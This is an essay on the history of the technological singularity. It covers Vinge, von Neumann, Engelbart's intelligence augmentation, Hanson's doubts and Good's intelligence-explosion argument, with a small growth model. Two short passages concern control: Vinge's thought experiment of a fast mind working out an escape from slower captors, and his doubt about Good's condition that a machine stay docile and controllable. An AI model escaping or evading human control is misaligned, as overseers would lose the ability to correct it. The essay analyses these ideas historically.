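# The technological singularity in Silicon Valley: smarter people or thinking machines

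## What the singularity means and where the term came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that earlier ways of predicting human affairs stop working. People in Silicon Valley have expected it, in one form or another, for decades. *Silicon Valley confronts the idea that the singularity is here* (Streitfeld, 2023), a New York Times article, describes two ways it could happen. People might add a computer's processing power to their own intelligence, or computers might grow so complex that they could "truly think".

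Augmentation means using technology to raise what people can think and do. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist most responsible for the modern idea of the singularity, called it intelligence amplification, or IA, as a counterpart to AI. A machine mind is a computer system that reasons and acts independently rather than assisting a person. A merger would join brain and computer so closely that they worked as one mind. It would probably need a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it without using muscles or the senses.

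Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary by author. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Popular usage blurs these terms. Streitfeld quotes Elon Musk telling CNBC in May 2023 that the arrival of AGI is called the singularity because what comes after is so hard to predict. His reason for the name is close to Vinge's, but Vinge required a machine that surpasses people, not just one that matches them.

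### From an obituary to *Omni*

Writers usually trace the term "singularity" to a sentence in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

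Ulam's recollection is thin evidence for what von Neumann thought. Ulam gave no date for the conversation. In the preceding sentence he quoted von Neumann as saying that humanity's interests might change and its present scientific curiosity might cease. He put no quotation marks around the remark about a singularity, so the phrase may be his own. He had also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter sent with the first draft, that the text was "written in haste" and still uncorrected (Ulam 1957). Nothing in the passage concerns intelligent machines.

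Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term. The function 1/z has an ordinary singularity at zero, called a pole, where its size grows without limit. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity there. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, it comes arbitrarily close to every value, so it has no limit, not even infinity. A page later Ulam used another mathematical term, "analytic continuation", to describe how von Neumann drew political forecasts from his knowledge of ancient history. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and no such extension can include a pole or an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two passages, though together they could be read as a claim that history would reach a point to which nobody could extrapolate. He may have meant only a sharp break.

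Von Neumann's own writing supports the reading that he had accelerating progress in mind. In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that technological evolution was still accelerating and that a growing crisis would probably outgrow all earlier patterns by 1980. In his account, human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, so people had mostly used faster technology to carry out larger operations over a wider area rather than finish sooner. This expansion relieved the strain while there was room for it, but by the 1950s the room was running out. With nuclear weapons, even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. In a later passage, reprinted in the online post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he blamed the crisis on the speed of progress and its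 probable further acceleration.

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave the word a different meaning. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, according to a 2001 interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He first used it in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine Omni. Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, a 2023 explainer, dates that first published use ten years too late. In the Omni piece, Vinge wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own" and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought this was already affecting science-fiction writers, who could set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war happened in between.

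Vinge said in the interview that he discussed Ulam's obituary in the early 1990s, when he was looking at precursors for a later essay. Von Neumann may therefore have influenced him less than the usual history suggests, though Vinge did not say he was unaware of the obituary in 1982. He also said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Both men expected a future that nobody could foresee, but for Vinge the fundamental reason was that technology would create something smarter than a human being.

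### Vinge's paper of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March, set the argument out at length. Within thirty years, he predicted, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. He listed four ways in which this could happen:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
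- Large computer networks, along with their users, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He treated the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since the failure of one would leave the others open.

Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, which all the routes except the biological one depend on. Hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and he extended that curve. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, each time counting from the present, so Vinge gave calendar years and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, but 2030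 has not yet passed.

Vinge acknowledged that his forecast could fail. Its dates depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and informed people's estimates differed by a factor of millions. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the power of a human brain. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed, which could mean that the machines were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. If that group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate design work as it grew more complex. Machines would still be powerful, but there would be no runaway.

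Vinge's argument that progress would speed up starts from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would progress at its own pace, and could create more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. This is Vinge's sharpest difference from von Neumann, whose 1955 essay treats the human pace as fixed, so that acceleration spreads outwards until it meets the limits of the globe. In Vinge's argument, faster minds set the pace. He remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge himself "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

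The paper distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge introduced it while arguing that nobody could safely keep such a mind locked up. If you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, one week of their time would give you about 19,000 years to work out an escape. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of canine life, would produce any human insight. In *Technological Singularity*, the version that Whole Earth Review printed that winter, Vinge (1993) tried to say a little more about what the strong kind would be like. Such minds would communicate at widely varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. Pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and self-awareness could grow or shrink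 to fit the problem.

Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumes the weak kind, but that the strong kind is the better guide to life after the singularity. This matters for his claim that the future is unknowable, because a person with enough time could in principle follow the reasoning of a mind that is merely fast. Anything people could never follow would have to come from strong superhumanity. The dog analogy makes such a mind plausible but doesn't show that one is possible.

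The four routes do not divide cleanly into augmentation and machine minds. Awake computers are machine minds, while intimate interfaces are augmentation that becomes a merger at the extreme. Biological improvement is also augmentation, since it raises what people can think, but the improved person need not use a computer, a possibility Streitfeld's summary leaves out. The waking network is the hardest to classify because it includes people and so is not simply a machine, yet the intelligence belongs to the whole, and no single user need be any cleverer than before. In 1993 Vinge classed networks with interfaces as IA, which he thought was probably easier than AI. In a conference talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) gave the internet and fine-grained distributed systems each a heading separate from both AI and IA, and now put biological research under IA.

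The two main routes also inspire different feelings. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Eden (2016) complained that writers used the same word for one of the greatest threats to human existence, when they meant AI, and for humanity's transcendence, when they meant IA. He thought this ambiguity had confused the whole debate.

### Three claims under one name

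The term is ambiguous in a second way, whether the route is smarter people or thinking machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted discussions of the singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form of this claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, that let people predict fairly precisely when a new technology will arrive.

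Vinge belongs to what Yudkowsky called the event horizon school, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. The school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. In the strong form of this claim, the future after that is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as smart. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. The strong claim has a limit, though, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still safely predict that it will win. Nor does unpredictability require superhuman minds. The SF Encyclopedia records the view that earlier versions of our own culture could not have predicted today's world of phones and networks.

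In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the name "intelligence explosion" to the runaway improvement that follows when machines design better machines. Researchers now also speak of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the AI systems that will do the next round of improving. Yudkowsky's broader version also covers augmented people who design the next brain-computer interface. In his strong version, modelled on a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that threshold, at an average of 0.9, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting itself, and the process dies out. At an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until something physical stops it.

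Gene sequencing fits the first of these claims but not the others. The LessWrong entry on the singularity lists it, along with computer chips and internet speed, as a clear case of exponential improvement. But its progress has been regular enough for people to project it forward, so it is not an example of an unknowable future, and sequencing machines do not design their successors.

According to Yudkowsky, the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecast assumes that an outsider can predict what superhuman minds will do, and that those minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did. The objection doesn't apply to Vinge's use of the hardware curve, because he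 extended it only as far as the singularity. He based his guesses about what would follow on thinking about strong superhumanity.

Eden argued the opposite, that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This fairly summarizes the literature after 1983, but it does not fit von Neumann, whom Eden credits with the term. Superintelligence appears neither in Ulam's sentence nor in the crisis von Neumann described in Fortune.

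Vinge also distinguished between a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours and give no obvious warning, and a soft takeoff, which would take years. He found it hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. A soft takeoff is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single point in time, and he acknowledged that people might still be debating when it had begun and ended.

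## The case for making people smarter with computers

The plan to raise human intelligence with machines is older than the idea of a singularity. Ross Ashby, J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart worked out most of it between 1956 and 1962, a generation before Vinge called it IA. All three thought unaided minds were inadequate for the problems people faced, but they disagreed about how much of the thinking machines should do.

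### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) started from the limits of the brain. Intelligence tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200, so he saw little use in waiting for another Archimedes. He compared this to the Romans, who might have thought of breeding stronger slaves for heavy work, when the real advance would come from steam. A workman of the 1950s could use about 1,000 horsepower, of which his muscles supplied a tenth of one horsepower. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, 10,000 to one, would give its user an IQ of a million.

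That number is rhetorical, because IQ ranks people against one another and means nothing that high, but the mechanism behind it is more serious. Ashby held that solving a problem comes down to selection, and that a genius stands out by being able to reject everything but the right answer. New ideas are easy to produce, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can generate any number of them, and a child who doodles for long enough will write down a correct equation.

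Ashby argued that machines can amplify selection as well as muscle power, even though a machine might seem able to select only what its designer built it to select. The job is done in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who hesitates between two plumbers and settles on Green makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. In his textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby supposed that building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection. If it then corrects the temperature of a water bath a hundred times a day for a year, it makes 36,500 one-bit selections, an amplification of about 36. The additional selection must have a source,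 just as a crane driver's additional power comes from coal.

Time was the obvious difficulty. If a solution consists of a thousand settings, each with a hundred possible values, no machine could ever try all the combinations. But if the machine could get each setting right separately, it would need at most 100,000 trials, which take little more than a day at one per second. Ashby thought that social and economic problems can probably be split, to some extent, into parts that can be solved separately, though he granted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

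Ashby's amplifier would have solved problems itself rather than helping people think. The user would set conditions, and the machine would search for an arrangement that satisfied them, which its designer need not have foreseen. Ashby's example was a stable society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and more than £500 a year for every family. This is closer to a machine mind than to augmentation, though later advocates of augmentation took the phrase from him. According to the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, the paper appeared in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who was about to become the leading advocate of artificial intelligence.

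### Licklider's interim

Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted people and machines to think together. In the spring and summer of 1957, before writing *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against background noise, but no two defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. It took him several hours of calculation to make the figures comparable, and then only a few seconds to see the answer. He was embarrassed to find that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical labour it would involve.

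Licklider admitted that a single subject, himself, was an inadequate sample. Even if his figure is right, it limits how much a purely clerical machine could help. If the machine did the whole 85 per cent instantly, he would get through the same thinking between six and seven times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from help with the other 15 per cent.

Computers in 1960 solved problems that someone had already fully formulated. J. C. R. Licklider hoped they could help earlier, while a person was still working out the question. This would require a much faster exchange between person and machine than the computers of the time allowed. He imagined a commander who formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer runs for less than six minutes and prints twenty feet of numbers, but by then the battle is over.

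Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the unlikely situations that no program covers. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. A large computer was too expensive for one person, so many users would have to share its time. He pictured "thinking centers" that, in ten or fifteen years, would combine a library with a computer and connect to one another over a network.

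Licklider accepted that this partnership might not last. He thought it wise to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for AI by "conceding dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", but he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history. He was therefore arguing for augmentation as a stage on the way to machine minds, and his argument fails only if the interim is too short to justify the effort.

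### Engelbart's system of person and tools

Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, made no such concession. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report to the US Air Force, argued that humanity's problems were growing in complexity faster than its population or its output. He also thought it unlikely that intelligence was what held people back. A person who has never seen a car or a telephone has the same basic abilities as anyone else, but cannot drive through traffic or call a meeting. What that person lacks is a set of things that other people have learned to use. Engelbart sorted these "augmentation means" into four classes:

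- Artifacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols attached to them.
- Methodology covers the procedures and strategies with which a person goes about solving a problem.
- Training brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

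Engelbart called the whole arrangement the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. In his account, the whole system solves problems. The term "intelligence amplification", which he credited to Ashby, came up during the study as a joke, and he rejected it at first because he did not plan to make anyone's brain cleverer. He accepted it once he had decided that intelligence comes from organisation. A brain is intelligent although its individual nerve cells are not, and a brain organised together with good tools can show more intelligence than the brain alone. The amplified intelligence therefore belongs to the combination, and a person loses most of it without the tools.

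Changing one part of such a system alters the others because skills build on one another. Writing a memo takes planning, composing, typing and distributing, and each of these uses simpler skills, down to the movement of a finger. The memo may itself be one small step in changing a policy.

Engelbart's main worked example was an imaginary writing machine. It resembles a fast electric typewriter, but it also prints an invisible code with each letter. The user can run a pencil-like reader over any line of an old draft, and the machine types that line out again. This directly saves only retyping, but once copying is easy, the writer can draft in any order, then rearrange the text and look at the result. Easily changed records also make it worthwhile to keep special files that feed into current work, and those files make more complicated procedures practical. So a change at the bottom of the hierarchy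 makes new things possible higher up. The effect also runs downwards, because a new high-level procedure can give a use to a simple ability that had none. Most of this is familiar to people who use word processors, but Engelbart described it when writers still retyped their drafts.

Engelbart and his colleagues also tried the experiment in reverse by writing with a pencil tied to a brick. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger if they hurried, and copying a passage twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart asked how commerce, government and mathematics would have developed without a handier writing tool. He suspected that their concepts would have been different, because people would have had less chance to work out long arguments on paper. The experiment shows only that a worse tool makes writing harder, and Engelbart claimed just a little intuitive support for the larger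 idea that the tools people use to handle symbols shape their language and thought.

The report makes its boldest numerical claims in a fictional demonstration, in which a researcher named Joe shows a visitor around the augmented office of the future. He says that three people working together on linked computers are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without them, and that newcomers get impressive results after fifteen hours of training. Engelbart had no such measurements, and he presented the whole programme as a hypothesis that needed testing.

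### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended augmenting computer programmers first. Their work follows exact rules, so a computer can help with it, and they can test whether a finished program works. Programmers would also build the augmentation systems, so if a laboratory gave its own programmers better tools, they would build the next ones faster.

Engelbart proposed letting a group of four to six people work freely, and telling them to get good at whatever programming their research required. They should make quick, rough improvements before careful ones, partly so they could use them right away and partly because, once more capable, they might find the original plan obsolete. If nobody could see an obvious gain after a year or so, they should start using more scientific method. Once the group had shown that the idea worked, he would divide the work. One group would keep improving the researchers'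 own tools, "lifting itself by the bootstraps up the scale of intellectual capability", while another turned the results into systems for the outside world. He later called this strategy bootstrapping.

The loop has the same form as recursive self-improvement, except that people are part of it and must learn each new tool before they can use it to build the next. Engelbart wrote that the human mind learns and acts in small steps. Better tools can make the steps more productive, and better training can shorten them, but he gave no reason to expect a loop that depends on human learning to speed up without limit. He expected gains comparable to those in personal mobility since the days of the horse and the sailing boat, an enormous change that took several generations.

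### From a demonstration to the personal computer

SRI gave Engelbart a laboratory, later called the Augmentation Research Center, where he put the plan into practice. On 9 December 1968, at a computer conference in San Francisco, he spent ninety minutes demonstrating the result, the oN-Line System (NLS). He edited text on a screen, jumped between linked documents and worked on a shared file with colleagues in Menlo Park, whose faces appeared on the display by video link. He pointed at things with a mouse, which he had conceived and his colleague Bill English had built.

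Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970, and English and several others left Engelbart to join it. There they met Robert Taylor, who had helped fund Engelbart's work from posts at NASA and the Pentagon. In 1973 PARC's researchers completed the Alto, a computer for one person, with a mouse and a screen that could show pictures as well as text. Steve Jobs of Apple saw their work in 1979, and Apple brought the mouse and windows to a mass market with the Macintosh in 1984.

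The personal computer is the best evidence that augmentation was practical. Within about twenty years of Engelbart's 1962 report, ordinary people were buying machines that let them rearrange text on a screen, much as he had predicted. But the personal computer carried out only part of his plan. NLS users learned a large set of commands, which they could enter with one hand on a five-key pad, and Engelbart thought the effort worthwhile. The designers at PARC and Apple wanted a machine that a beginner could use almost at once. In the terms of Engelbart's framework, they spread the artifacts widely, with less methodology and training. Sales also don't measure how much better buyers could think, which is what Engelbart had set out to test.

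### Two laboratories on either side of Stanford

McCarthy, who had proposed the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, moved to Stanford University in 1962 and soon founded its AI laboratory, SAIL. The lab later occupied a building in the hills behind the campus, a few miles from Engelbart's group. In *What the Dormouse Said* (2005) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), the journalist John Markoff presents the contrast between the two groups as a founding split of Silicon Valley. McCarthy wanted to simulate human abilities in a machine, while Engelbart wanted to extend the abilities of people. McCarthy's early proposal to the Pentagon suggested that a thinking machine might take about a decade. According to Markoff, designers have faced the same choice ever since, between systems that replace people and systems that help them.

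The two laboratories had different aims, but their histories overlap. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency funded both. Licklider took charge of its computing office in October 1962 and supported both laboratories, consistent with his view that symbiosis would come first and machine minds later. McCarthy had been an early champion of time-sharing, which Licklider had listed among the things symbiosis needed. Engelbart named artificial intelligence as one of the disciplines from which augmentation research should borrow its tools.

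People also moved between the two camps, and Markoff himself describes two who did. Bill Duvall worked on Shakey, a mobile robot built by SRI's own AI group, before he joined Engelbart and became one of the programmers of NLS. Both groups were at SRI, so the division existed within SRI as well as between the two laboratories. Terry Winograd became known at MIT for SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks. He arrived at Stanford in the 1970s as an AI researcher, came to doubt that such programs could ever understand language, and turned to designing software around the people who use it. PARC recruited from both camps. Alan Kay and Larry Tesler, who did much to shape its graphical interface, had each spent time at SAIL.

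Neither laboratory spoke of a singularity. SRI sold NLS to the company Tymshare in the late 1970s, and Stanford absorbed SAIL into its computer science department in 1980, two years before Vinge first used the term. The split Markoff describes was a disagreement about what computers are for. Later writers reinterpreted it as a disagreement about how to reach superhuman intelligence, and Vinge was among the first to present the two approaches as routes to the singularity.

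### Vinge's easier road

In 1993, Vinge thought that augmenting people was probably a much easier way to create superhuman intelligence than the AI projects people usually imagine. "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved", he wrote, and it should be easier to build on human abilities than to work out what we are and then make machines that are all of that. An augmentation laboratory can start with the perception, common sense and ability to learn that evolution has already given people, but an AI laboratory must reproduce these abilities before it can improve on them.

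He offered a biological precedent, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an accessory to more primitive life in growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that partnership between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. On either view, something that starts as a helper can develop into something new and more capable. If computers are the helpers now, the precedent is not entirely reassuring for people, whom they might surpass.

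Vinge thought that much of this work was under way without anyone recognising it. A person with a doctorate and a good workstation, he guessed, could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He listed projects that computer scientists could begin at once:

- Teams of a person and a computer could take on problems usually left to machines, such as hill-climbing, which searches for a better solution by small steps that each improve the score. With many variables at once, nobody can picture the landscape, so the team would need new kinds of display to bring human intuition to bear.
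- Chess tournaments could admit such teams. Programs already beat almost all human players, but few people had asked what a person could do with that power. Organisers did later hold such events.
- Local networks could make a group of people more effective than its members. Vinge suggested treating the group as a "combination organism", with rules of order that keep its attention on the task and separate members' expertise from their egos.

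He also wanted decision-support programs to take guidance from their users as well as give it, and he looked ahead to direct links with the brain. He had hoped to find that augmentation was also clearly the safer route, but he could not convince himself.

His main argument holds for the starting point. In 1993 no program had anything like a person's general competence, and a team that includes a person has it from the start. The next steps may still be hard. Evolution solved the hard problems, but the brain was not designed to be extended, and engineers cannot edit it as they edit a program. The argument is also in tension with his own account of why progress would speed up, which depends on minds that run faster than ours. A person with a workstation still reads, decides and learns at a human pace, however quickly the workstation answers. And a full score on a written test would show at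 most a better version of the intelligence the test measures, which is well short of strong superhumanity.

### When the easy gains run out

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt about augmentation in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did so, Vinge responded, and an open two-week discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Hanson argued that people who set out to raise human intelligence will try the easy methods first, and once they have used those up, each further gain will be harder to find. Being somewhat smarter will help them look, but it may not help enough to make up for the greater difficulty, in which case progress will slow.

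A group that keeps using new tools to improve itself may still get nowhere near a singularity. Suppose the first round of tools makes the group 20 per cent more effective, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 20 percentage points, 10, 5 and so on, and the total never reaches 40, however many rounds the group completes.

During the open discussion, Hanson also questioned whether faster thought leads to faster progress. He read Vinge as claiming that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved, and saw immediate problems with this if progress meant what economists usually measure, such as growth in world output.

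Ten years later Hanson applied the same scepticism to Engelbart by name, in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2013), published as a book. Its first two chapters are Hanson's "Fund UberTool?" and "Engelbart as UberTool?". UberTool is an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it could outgrow the rest of the economy. Engelbart had also aimed for tools that improve one another, and his tools were good, but no such takeover followed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones. He argued that the small ones usually accumulate across a wide community of makers and users, so one laboratory cannot supply them all, however well its tools improve one another.

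The best reply to Hanson's argument is in Engelbart's framework. The argument works if the stock of possible improvements is more or less fixed, so that taking the easy ones leaves only hard ones. Engelbart thought each improvement changes the stock. For a writer with an ordinary typewriter, an elaborate system of cross-referenced files is more trouble than it is worth. If the same writer can copy text quickly, that system becomes an easy gain, even though the writer is no cleverer. Engelbart expected improvements to continue until dozens of disciplines, from engineering to psychology, had stopped advancing.

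But new possibilities must arrive fast enough, and be large enough, to replace the ones already taken. This is Yudkowsky's chain-reaction condition applied to a research group. Engelbart showed how one improvement can lead to others, but not that each leads, on average, to more than one of similar size. His laboratory ran the loop for more than a decade and produced a burst of inventions early on, then lost staff and money. The slowdown fits Hanson's expectation but is weak evidence for it, because a small group losing its best programmers to Xerox would slow down under either theory.

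A 2013 post on the economics site Econlib about the published debate argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. It added that clever adults don't usually get cleverer with age, and that even those who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to manage it. The point about adults doesn't count against Engelbart's proposal, because he never proposed to raise anyone's native intelligence. A researcher with the same brain can do far more with a computer than with a brick and a pencil. The point about leveling off does apply to his proposal, but a process can level off very far above where it started.

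That possibility matters because Vinge, in his response to the 1998 discussion, reduced his position to two claims. The first was that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. The second was that such an intelligence would bring forms of progress qualitatively harder to understand than those of the past. Neither claim requires the gains to keep compounding forever. If the easy improvements took a team of people and computers past strong superhumanity and then stopped, Vinge's singularity would still have happened, even though Hanson was right about diminishing returns. Neither man could predict how far the easy improvements would go.

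## The case for machines that outthink people

In Engelbart's loop, people had to learn each new tool before they could build the next. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, proposed a loop with no people in it. Turing had come close to the idea first. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's opinion in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, added that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

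Three years later, Good (1962) sketched a way to get there. The human form had taken only a million years to evolve, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

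### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument the form that later writers quote. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and people will be able to build one.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
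3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The second half of step 1 is a forecast. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, with a great many parts working in parallel, even though a computer's pulses might be a million times as fast as the brain's.

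In Good's argument, the first machine is a better designer than the people who made it, so it can make something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. An article on Gizmodo calls this "a simple and elegant proof", but it falls short of one because it doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. The gains could shrink each time, as in the earlier example of a group improving its own tools. Progress would then level off even though every machine improved on the last. For an explosion, Good's argument also requires each gain to make the next one at least as easy.

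He also attached a different kind of condition. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers left out that clause. Vinge quoted the sentence in full but thought the condition unrealistic, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The condition concerns whether people could safely leave inventing to machines. It has no bearing on whether an explosion happens, since a disobedient machine could design its successor just as well.

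### The arithmetic of an explosion

A small model shows how much depends on the missing premise. Let I be the capability of the machines that design machines, starting at 1, and suppose it grows according to

dI/dt = c × I^p

where c is 0.1 a year. At the start, capability grows at 10 per cent a year whatever the value of p. The exponent p determines how strongly a more capable machine speeds up further growth.

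| Exponent | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| p = 2 | 1.25 | 2.00 | infinite | – |

With p at 0.5, growth never stops, but each further gain of 10 per cent takes longer. With p at 1, each gain takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p at 2, the gains come faster and faster, and the formula, I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), divides by zero in year ten. Only values of p above 1 give a singularity in the mathematical sense. It arrives after 1/(c × (p − 1)) years, which is year 20 for p = 1.5 and year 100 for p = 1.1. Good's missing premise is, in effect, that p is at least 1.

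Early measurements would do little to distinguish the cases. After two years the three values are within 4 per cent of one another, even though one of the curves ends only eight years later.

The case of p = 2 corresponds to an argument about speed that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a short version that Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and the engineers are themselves programs running on those computers. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Hardware would grow exponentially even if the engineers always worked at the same speed, which accounts for one power of I, and their own acceleration accounts for the second. Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He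 later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed either the date or the argument.

Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would limit any runaway growth in intelligence, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near that limit, so growth that stopped there could still go far beyond us.

Steady exponential growth might feel like a singularity too, because human capability would not grow with that of the machines. Suppose p is 1 and c is 2 a year, so that machine capability doubles about every four months. Machines would take 14 months to get from a tenth of human capability to parity, and another 14 months to reach ten times human capability. This growth would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with no special point. But the change would still be abrupt enough to make earlier ways of predicting human affairs useless to a government or school system that plans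 years ahead.

The model also assumes that capability can be measured on a scale, which is true of computing speed but may not be true of intelligence. Chalmers points out that someone could always choose a measure on which the argument fails. For example, exponential growth in I becomes linear if we measure the logarithm of I instead. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with our intuitions about which minds are far more intelligent than others.

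### Moravec and the computing power of a brain

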